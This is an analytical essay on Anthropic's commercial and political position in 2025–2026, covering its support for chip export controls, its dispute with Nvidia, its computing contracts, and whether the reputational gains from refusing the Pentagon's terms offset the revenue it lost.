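Anthropic lost goodwill among officials by defending state laws. Its support for export controls, government limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips abroad, put it in conflict with Nvidia, whose products it needs. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* noted in May 2025 that Nvidia's hardware powers most of the world's AI models, including Anthropic's.

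A supplier in that position can hurt a customer by sending scarce chips to the customer's rivals, and Anthropic has had no chips to spare. Its prospectus described customer demand that consistently exceeded its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In a November 2026 survey cited by Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

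Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also has influence with the President. An opinion column in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, says he deterred Trump from regulating AI and put the President on speakerphone at a conference. A company seeking favours from Washington would have had good reason not to annoy him.

### From lobsters to North Korea

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to close what it called a loophole for the H20, an Nvidia chip that US export controls did not then cover. It also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements with the United States before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips (Export Compliance Daily, *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, 2025).

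On 30 April Anthropic backed the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation due to take effect two weeks later. The rule let close allies buy chips with few restrictions, allowed adversaries such as China almost none, and set limits for a large group of countries in between. Buyers in that middle group could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked for a lower threshold, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below the existing one. It also said that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others alongside live lobsters.

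Nvidia called these stories "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025). Nvidia, which had a great deal to lose from the rule, made the capture charge more than five months before Sacks did. Huang had just told members of Congress that the rule would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company". The administration scrapped the rule in May despite Anthropic's support for it.

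The quarrel became personal in June, when Huang told reporters at the VivaTech conference in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei replied on the Big Technology podcast that he had never said anything like that, and called the claim an outrageous lie.

Later evidence on smuggling has favoured Anthropic. Waters (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, recalls Huang saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. Waters, a critic of Anthropic's finances, also relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had put nearly $2 billion of Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that served Chinese customers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts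 of power ended up in China. This evidence doesn't confirm the lobster story, but Nvidia had used the odd anecdotes to dismiss a problem that turned out to be large.

Around the start of 2026, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Amodei called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January, reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), he also joked about bragging that Boeing had made the casings.

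The timing made Amodei's criticism riskier than the argument over lobsters. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. Amodei was also attacking the President's decision, eleven days after Hegseth had ordered that AI contracts include the "any lawful use" clause and while Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon.

The H200 decision had less effect than either man expected. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government was restricting some of the sales. In November Huang resigned after reports of affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, after Trump personally invited him back. Meanwhile the Commerce Department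 issued a 132-page rule that requires licences for chips going to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, and limits how much computing Chinese companies can rent abroad.

Huang told Congress in December that a total ban would push China to build up its own industry. He still wanted to sell China older chips. Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate* judged that his Senate hearing had gone badly and expected controls to tighten substantially. By then Anthropic's position, which had looked isolated in January, was close to the consensus in Congress.

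### Did Nvidia make Anthropic pay?

Anthropic could have lost chips, paid more for them or lost Nvidia's investment.

Anthropic's access to Nvidia chips grew after Davos. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus on a series of agreements, signed between May and October, to rent Nvidia-powered computing from SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The first was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to the investment site inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026). By October the total was about $3.1 billion a month. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's other large computing contracts, using figures that Mowshowitz and Mint's *Anthropic IPO* take from the prospectus and press reports on it.

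| Supplier | Main chips | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's TPUs | $111 billion in cloud services, and $125–150 billion for chips from 2028 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 |
| Lambda and Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $86 billion by 2034 |
| Microsoft | Not specified | $31 billion |

Computing on Nvidia chips therefore accounts for at least $206 billion of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic had committed by October, or about a quarter. Anthropic doesn't buy the chips from Nvidia directly, but rents computing from companies that have bought them or will buy them. This limits what Nvidia can do in a dispute, because it can slow deliveries to a cloud company but can't take back chips that SpaceX already owns.

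The contracts with Lambda and Nscale are in doubt. Patience reports that Anthropic may end the Lambda deal because Lambda missed a deadline, and that the Nscale deal depends on financing that Nscale had yet to find. Nvidia had just said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting such companies, known as neoclouds. But that policy applies to neoclouds in general, and Nvidia announced it while Huang was out of office, so it doesn't look like punishment of Anthropic.

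It is harder to tell whether Anthropic paid a higher price. There is no public evidence of a surcharge, but Anthropic blacked out many prices in the contracts it filed with its prospectus, and the rent a cloud company charges depends on many things besides Nvidia's attitude toward Anthropic.

Nvidia went ahead with the investment. Talks about a $10 billion purchase had become public in September, in the same week that Nvidia backed the French lab Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*). Under the terms in the amended prospectus, Nvidia would buy at the public offering price immediately after the listing and receive non-voting Class N shares (Financial Express, *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*). Nvidia therefore got no formal say over Anthropic's policy positions. Google bought the same amount on the same terms, and five other suppliers bought smaller stakes.

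*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the offering price at $83, so Nvidia's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares. At the first day's close of $97.17, they were worth about $11.7 billion. Nvidia had good commercial reasons to invest, whatever Huang thought of Amodei. Anthropic was becoming one of the world's largest buyers of computing, and most of its big contracts were for chips that compete with Nvidia's.

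If Nvidia had withdrawn, Anthropic would still have had the $10 billion of shares to sell, so it would have lost only the difference between Nvidia's terms and the next buyer's. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings*. Amodei couldn't have counted on that demand in January, but he did know that Amazon and Google were already funding Anthropic and had good reason to want it less dependent on Nvidia.

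### How far Google's and Amazon's chips help

Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), summarising a Fortune article, says that Anthropic wrote its own software to spread work across all four, partly to rely less on any one supplier. Few AI companies can do this, and it leaves Anthropic with less to lose from Nvidia's displeasure. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its work runs on each chip.

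Anthropic will probably rely on Nvidia chips more heavily in 2027 than its long-term contracts imply. Google's $125–150 billion of chips won't start arriving until 2028, and inter.capital says a separate supply of about 3.5 gigawatts of Broadcom-designed TPUs will start in 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI, at $3.1 billion a month, come to about $37 billion a year, roughly half of the $70 billion that Patience says Anthropic owes for computing over the next 12 months.

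The alternatives are also expensive to finance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay rent on Broadcom equipment with debt instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain conditions. At 9%, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. A credit analyst quoted in *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026) said that if Anthropic stopped paying, lenders would find it harder to lease the chips Broadcom makes for Google to another company than to lease Nvidia's, because fewer companies can use Google's.

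Anthropic was using Amazon's and Google's chips for ordinary reasons of price and supply, and would presumably have signed similar contracts if Amodei had never mentioned North Korea, so it would be wrong to attribute this interest to the quarrel. The diversification matters because it lowered the cost Anthropic could expect from a dispute with Nvidia. It also replaced some dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell rival AI models and, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has not started a comparable public dispute with any of them.

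### What controls do to Anthropic's competitors

Chip controls are a much purer case of raising rivals' costs than disclosure laws, which bind Anthropic too. Anthropic can still buy whatever American chips it can afford. In its April 2025 submission, it estimated the controls' effect, arguing that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek needed two to four times as much power to match American results, and that by 2027 countries using older chips could face training costs ten times higher.

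Chinese developers compete mainly on price. *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Airbnb and Coinbase use Chinese AI tools, which are often cheaper and easier to customise than models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If export controls delay or weaken the next generation of Chinese open-weight models, some of those customers will pay for Claude.

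Export controls could also ease Anthropic's own shortage of computing power, since Nvidia can sell chips to other buyers if it can't sell them to China. Trump recognised this when he approved H200 sales to China, requiring adequate supply in the United States first.

Amodei has played down the commercial gain. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), he said in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese competitors among business customers. If so, the gain was small at the time. But the claim is his own, and it leaves out customers who never asked Anthropic for a quote. It also covers a period when, by his account, controls were helping to keep Chinese models behind.

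Huang's main argument is that export bans protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from American competition and force them to improve. If he is right, the commercial case for the bans is weaker, as well as the security case. Chinese labs would eventually train on cheap domestic chips, and Anthropic would face a stronger rival after a few years of relief. But Beijing's own limits on H200 purchases suggest that it wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does. If so, American policy has less effect than Huang implies.

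Anthropic would also get most of these gains without saying anything, because others were already lobbying for controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls protect 3% of an annual revenue of $80 billion, or $2.4 billion, and that Anthropic's public support makes them 5 percentage points more likely. That support is then worth $120 million a year. If it also creates a 5% chance of a supply squeeze costing $5 billion, its expected cost is $250 million, and a company that cared only about profit would leave the lobbying to others. If Anthropic's support instead makes controls 20 points more likely, it is worth $480 million, and the same company would speak up. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, though the scrapping of the Diffusion Rule and the approval of the H200 suggest that Anthropic had little influence in 2025.

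### Supporters with nothing to gain from Claude

Supporters of controls believe that computing power largely determines who can build the most capable AI. The United States and its allies lead in making chips, so they can deny this input to a military rival. Amodei told Bloomberg that America was many years ahead of China in chipmaking, and he thinks selling chips gives that lead away just as AI becomes decisive for national power. Supporters also reject the argument that sales keep China dependent. In January Amodei wrote that selling chips would boost China's own chip industry, the opposite of Huang's prediction.

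In December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of cryptographic systems now in use. The models responsible had trained on Blackwell chips, and the newsletter Sinocism cited this fact as a reason to doubt Huang's plan to sell China earlier generations of chips.

Many people who hold these views have no evident stake in Anthropic. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology for Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the November rule was imperfect but closed several real loopholes. He also described the evidence of smuggling that the rule responds to. Relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had been among the eight largest importers of AI chips. A sceptic might discount McGuire as part of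 Anthropic's circle, since the company has hired from the Biden administration, but that objection doesn't apply to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who wants more restrictions on chips, or Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, who told the Senate in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, came close to Anthropic's position on the Diffusion Rule for its own reasons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers and doing more to stop smuggling to China, while treating partners such as India and Poland more generously. It also warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets and slow AI development.

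Not all of the rule's opponents sell chips. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that existing rules already blocked sales of advanced chips to China, and that the new limits would fall on about 150 other countries. Support for those limits is the part of Anthropic's 2025 position that fits the security case least well. The limits would hamper smugglers, but they would also hold back AI developers in those countries, and Anthropic openly welcomed the rule's pressure to keep the largest training projects in America. However, it also suggested letting those countries buy more chips if they had secure data centres, which a company trying to block foreign rivals would have had no reason to suggest.

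### Conviction or self-interest?

Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence of either sincerity or self-interest. A sincere company would support them because it fears powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian state, and a selfish company would support them because they hamper cheap competitors. If the sincere company would do so 90% of the time and the selfish one 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and an observer who began at even odds would put sincerity at about 55%. The support of disinterested people doesn't raise that figure much. It shows that an honest person could hold the view, which hardly anyone disputes, and it also helps a selfish company hide its motives.

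Amodei's remark at Davos, which compared an investor's sales to nuclear proliferation, is somewhat better evidence of conviction. Most companies avoid saying such things about an investor, and Anthropic could have kept its policy without the insult. The remark did little to improve the policy's chances and antagonised both Nvidia and the President. However, it won headlines, and Amodei had reason to think Nvidia wouldn't drop a large customer over it. The remark is also further evidence against short-term capture, though it overlaps with the Pentagon refusal, which showed the same willingness to cross the administration.

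Anthropic's response to a rule the administration is considering could distinguish commercial from security motives better than any evidence so far. The rule is meant to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI models by making them disclose which ones they use. It would not keep chips from the Chinese military, but it would steer customers like Airbnb towards American models. In July Amodei argued that barring American firms from Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. If Anthropic lobbies for the disclosure rule anyway, the commercial explanation of its China policy will look much stronger.

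## Whether reputational gains repaid the losses

A company that turns down money on principle can earn some of it back. Consumers may buy its product out of sympathy, businesses may trust it more, good staff may be easier to hire and keep, and investors may pay more for its shares. Such gains reduce the net cost of Anthropic's refusals. Most of the evidence concerns the Pentagon dispute, which drew far more public attention than the China ban or the defence of state laws.

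We can use the gains Anthropic received to work out how much it lost in the end by refusing, but not why it refused. Only the gains it expected on 26 February, when Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, could have influenced that decision.

### Consumers

Claude ranked 131st on Apple's US App Store in late January, according to the app-download tracker Sensor Tower (2026). It had reached 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's move to put advertising in ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Claude first entered the top ten on 13 February (9to5Mac, 2026, *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*) and took first place on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. By then free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year and daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but both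 figures include the effect of the advertisements.

OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Anthropic lost its business there, and ChatGPT users reacted angrily. Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*, an Associated Press report, adds that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% that Saturday. We can't tell from these percentages how many people left, because they come without counts. OpenAI had just reported 900 million weekly users, and someone who deletes the app may still use the website.

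ChatGPT returned to first place in the app chart around 9 March, when Anthropic sued the government, and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. But an app chart mostly measures new downloads over a short period, and Claude kept its new users better than its ranking suggests. The table shows Claude's share of daily users of mobile chatbot apps, from the analytics firm Apptopia, and the share of businesses paying Anthropic, from the corporate-card company Ramp.

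| 2026 | Claude's share of daily mobile chatbot users | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| February | About 4% | 24.4% |
| March | 10% | 30.6% |
| April | 13.1% | 34.4% |
| By June | About 17% | |
| August | | 43.8% |

The refusal came at the end of February, so its effect should appear in March. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 7.4 million downloads of Claude that month, nearly three times February's total. Claude's share gained more percentage points in March than in any other month, but its proportional growth was about the same as in February. It multiplied by roughly 2.7 in February and by 2.5 in March. Claude might therefore have had a good March without the refusal, although the effect of the Super Bowl would normally have faded by then.

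Apptopia (2026) attributed the rise largely to product improvements and install campaigns, noting that Claude had been climbing since late January. It also found that Claude's churn, the rate at which users abandon an app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. People were therefore already staying with Claude for longer before the dispute peaked, which gave the new arrivals in March a better chance of staying too. The refusal probably brought in many people who would otherwise have come later or not at all, but nobody has separated them from the other new users.

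Anthropic's reputational gains came partly from OpenAI's mistakes. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting Trump. Altman admitted the timing of the Pentagon deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic knew rivals were willing to step in, but it could hardly have foreseen that one would handle the announcement so badly.

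The new users also had little reason to be loyal. Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT. It found that only 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude in May, up from 1.4% in January. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that only 17.6% used a single platform. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main tool, 11 came from ChatGPT, but 14 people are too few to support conclusions about the market.

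### Business customers

Anthropic's finances depend more on what companies spend than on consumer enthusiasm. Ramp's index counts businesses that pay an AI company by corporate card or invoice, which makes it better evidence than a survey of intentions. However, Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American companies, and the index gives a firm spending $50 the same weight as one spending $5 million.

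Anthropic's adoption rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, its largest monthly gain until then. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, the economist Ara Kharazian noted that Claude was winning customers even though OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper and roughly as good. He suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude after the backlash against OpenAI. The dates don't support this explanation for February's gain, because OpenAI didn't sign its agreement until the evening of the 27th.

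March is a fairer test because the designation was in force for most of the month, and adoption rose by a further 6.3 points. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". In finance, where Anthropic's executives had sworn that negotiations were stalling, 52% of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic and 46% were paying OpenAI. This is good evidence that the boycott those executives feared did not spread through the ordinary economy. It is weaker evidence that businesses were rewarding Anthropic for its stand, since they may not have cared.

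Anthropic's adoption had also been rising for some time. VentureBeat (2026) puts it at under 8% in April 2025, when OpenAI's was about 32%. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, so most were adding a second supplier. By April Anthropic was ahead, despite outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Goodwill may have helped Anthropic through these problems, or developers may have found its coding tools hard to give up.

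The revenue figures don't show whether the refusal raised or lowered sales either, because the growth trend depends on when in February one of them was recorded. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May. It had been about $9 billion at the start of the year. If the $14 billion figure dates from the start of February, growth slowed from about 56% a month before the dispute peaked to 35% afterwards. If it dates from the end of February, growth sped up from about 25% a month to 50%.

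More detailed figures suggest that the growth came from the product. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September, after allowing for those who had left. Customers who increase their spending ninefold are mostly giving Claude more work. Moral approval might persuade a company to choose Claude, but it doesn't create a need for nine times as much software.

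Growth then slowed while Anthropic's reputation for principle was still intact. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) shows adoption rising by only 0.34 points in August. If customers had been buying Claude mainly because they admired Anthropic, a few disappointing models should have mattered less.

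### Recruitment and retention

Staff were the only audience whose reaction Anthropic could predict with some confidence. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*, written between Hegseth's ultimatum and his deadline, said that Anthropic's reputation for safety had helped it recruit leading researchers, and that Amodei faced strong internal pressure to stand firm. Signing would therefore have carried a risk too, because some of the people who had joined Anthropic for its principles might have left.

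This loss could have been large. By September Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and had earned over $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the previous 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. If signing had driven away 2% of them, and Anthropic had lost that much for each departure, the total would have been roughly $700 million. That estimate may be too high, because colleagues would cover much of the work, Anthropic could hire replacements, and revenue was much lower in February. But a few senior researchers may be worth far more than the average.

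The evidence on what happened afterwards is mostly anecdotal. 9to5Mac reported that more than 30 people working in the industry signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Strover's *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead robotics researcher resigned over the company's Pentagon contract. These events suggest that some AI researchers cared about the dispute, but a real test would compare job applications, accepted offers and resignations before and after February. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because staff also had a good financial reason to stay. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicted that the November listing would make thousands of current and former employees paper millionaires.

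Staff pressure makes the refusal weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. A chief executive who cared only about future rules would also refuse if signing meant losing his best researchers. But a company that has hired people who will hold it to its principles has somewhat limited its own choices, and few companies would do that as part of a deception.

### Investors

The public offering is the most obvious sign that the dispute did Anthropic no lasting financial harm. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. With about $26 billion of private placements, the total came to more than $107 billion. The share price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $380 billion in February.

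If investors had paid extra for a reputation for integrity, Anthropic's value should have risen faster than its revenue. They paid about $27 for each dollar of annualised revenue in February and about $21 at the end of May, when they valued the company at $965 billion. At the offering price they paid about $23 for each dollar of August's revenue, and less for each dollar of November's if revenue had grown since. This ratio often falls as a company grows, so the figures don't rule out a premium for reputation, but they show no sign of one.

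The Paypers reports that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value were as high as $2 trillion early in October and fell to about $1.5 trillion or less after the company briefed prospective buyers on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November, talks moved to $1.2–1.3 trillion.

The prospectus also disclosed that buyers would have little power over future refusals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a single special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Buyers accepted these terms in exchange for the company's growth. Their tolerance of Anthropic's principles has some value to the company, but it is less than a reward for holding them.

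### What the reputation costs

Anthropic's reputation has drawbacks too, and its prospectus describes some of them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) quotes a warning that the company's stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". What it warned of had already happened twice, with the Pentagon's ban and June's export order. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to change its behaviour. A company that wanted only publicity could have softened its position once it had the customers.

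Hegseth was still attacking Anthropic in June, when he posted that the Pentagon had thrown the company out "forever" and that each passing day proved it right, according to Fortune. Asked about the risk to Anthropic, an analyst in the same article said, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* predicts trouble from Democrats too, because voters in both parties dislike data centres and worry about losing jobs to AI. Anthropic's stand on weapons doesn't address those concerns or complaints about higher electricity bills.

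Even people who agreed with Anthropic could be critical of it. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed with Amodei that chatbots were too unreliable for weapons. But she told the Associated Press that "he caused this mess", because she thought Anthropic had done more than any other company to exaggerate what its models could do. Sacks reposted a remark calling the dispute a "Hype Tax". Strover saw "no real hero" in the affair, because the Pentagon had already used Claude widely, including through Palantir, a data company deeply involved in surveillance.

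A reputation for principle is also easy to damage. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes safety and support for regulation as part of the company's brand and accuses it of backing only the bills it prefers. The safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill judged it by the standard the company had set for itself in June. The same draft would have disappointed fewer people if it had come from a competitor that had promised less.

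### Was the refusal publicity?

George Landrith, president of the Frontiers of Freedom Institute, argued in the Washington Examiner article *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* that Anthropic's apparent loss had become a "branding coup" within days, with soaring downloads and fresh excitement about a stock market listing. Landrith had organised a coalition letter urging Hegseth to cancel Anthropic's contract.

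Landrith also argued that the red lines had no practical value. Mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, he wrote, and Pentagon policy already requires human responsibility for weapons, so Anthropic was demanding protections it already had. If he is right, the company gave up very little in substance and chose a fight that made it look good. But by the same reasoning, the Pentagon could have accepted the two restrictions, since they covered things it didn't intend to do. Both sides acted as though the clause mattered, and Amodei had argued that existing law left gaps.

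The argument also relies on what happened later. Downloads rose after the refusal, but that doesn't show Anthropic refused in order to raise them. Defenders reply that nobody could have counted on the outcome, and some contemporary forecasts support them. On 5 March, when Claude was already at the top of the charts, the analyst Dan Ives said Anthropic had "touched the third rail" and that companies would put their "pencils down" on projects with it, according to *Anthropic’s Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns* (2026). In November he called Anthropic's public offering a sign of "strong appetite", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). If a professional analyst could misjudge the effect a week after the refusal, Amodei can't have been sure of it beforehand.

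Even so, an uncertain gain can influence a decision. Understanding AI pointed out before the deadline that Anthropic could easily afford to lose a $200 million contract when it expected $18 billion in revenue that year. It also suggested that some companies, if forced to choose, would drop the Pentagon rather than Claude. Anthropic knew that its staff and many of its customers valued its caution. Within hours of the designation, it published its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, which was clearly written for an audience, and Axios quoted its promise that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

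| Possible gain | What Anthropic could see on 26 February | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Claude already in the top ten, and a rival deal likely | First place two days later, and a much larger share of daily users by April |
| Business buyers | A reputation for caution, but a threatened designation that could drive customers away | Faster adoption in March, for reasons nobody has separated |
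| Staff | A known recruiting advantage, and pressure to refuse | A supportive court brief and a resignation at OpenAI |
| Investors | A $380 billion valuation, and a listing that a fight with Washington could endanger | A record offering, with no visible premium for reputation |

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge of users as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics assumed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants careful companies to succeed, but it makes the refusal weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic also learned something in March about how people react when it defies the government, so any later refusal of this kind will be even weaker evidence.

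### A break-even calculation

How large did the gains have to be? Estimating this with hindsight requires four assumptions:

- The dispute cost Anthropic $500 million of government revenue in 2026, which is in line with its executives' sworn estimates.
- The lost or paused private deals came to little, because Lin blocked the wider boycott.
- A dollar of government revenue was as profitable as any other dollar.
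- Only revenue from April to September counts as a possible gain.

Anthropic earned about $28.5 billion in those six months. The refusal repaid its cost if at least 1.8% of that revenue came from customers Anthropic would not otherwise have had. That share is small, and it is plausible that Anthropic reached it.

Consumer subscriptions alone probably did not repay the losses. At an assumed $20 a month for ten months, replacing $500 million would take 2.5 million extra subscribers. Claude had roughly 5 million more downloads in March than in February, so about half of those extra users would have had to subscribe and stay subscribed through the end of the year. Any repayment would therefore have come mostly from businesses, where the effect of the refusal is hardest to see.

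Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably made both the loss and the gain smaller than the revenue figures imply. Ramp reported that Anthropic was turning customers away because it couldn't serve them, so the extra demand brought in less money than it would have otherwise. But Anthropic could also resell the capacity the government stopped using, which would have reduced the loss. This comparison leaves out the public-sector business that Anthropic had hoped to build over five years, and that loss could grow long after the publicity from the app charts fades.

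In the earlier illustration of what Anthropic could foresee in February, its expected loss was $750 million. Its projected revenue for the year was $18 billion, or $15 billion over the remaining ten months, so the refusal would have had to raise sales by 5% over those months to break even.

A company interested only in money would also have had to consider that the public might side with the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a favourable reaction would add 10% to the $15 billion, or $1.5 billion, and a hostile one would remove 5%, or $750 million, beyond the penalties already counted. Refusing would then be profitable only if the chance of a favourable reaction were above two-thirds. If a favourable reaction would add 20%, the chance would only have to be above 40%.

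A company pursuing long-term capture would also count the value of later rules as a gain. If it expected the refusal to win it $500 million in political influence, the two-thirds in the first case would fall to about 44%. But the refusal would have had to impress the people who write those rules, and most of the lawmakers likely to admire a stand against Hegseth were then in the minority in Congress. Their party won a majority eight months later, in an election where many of its candidates campaigned against data centres.
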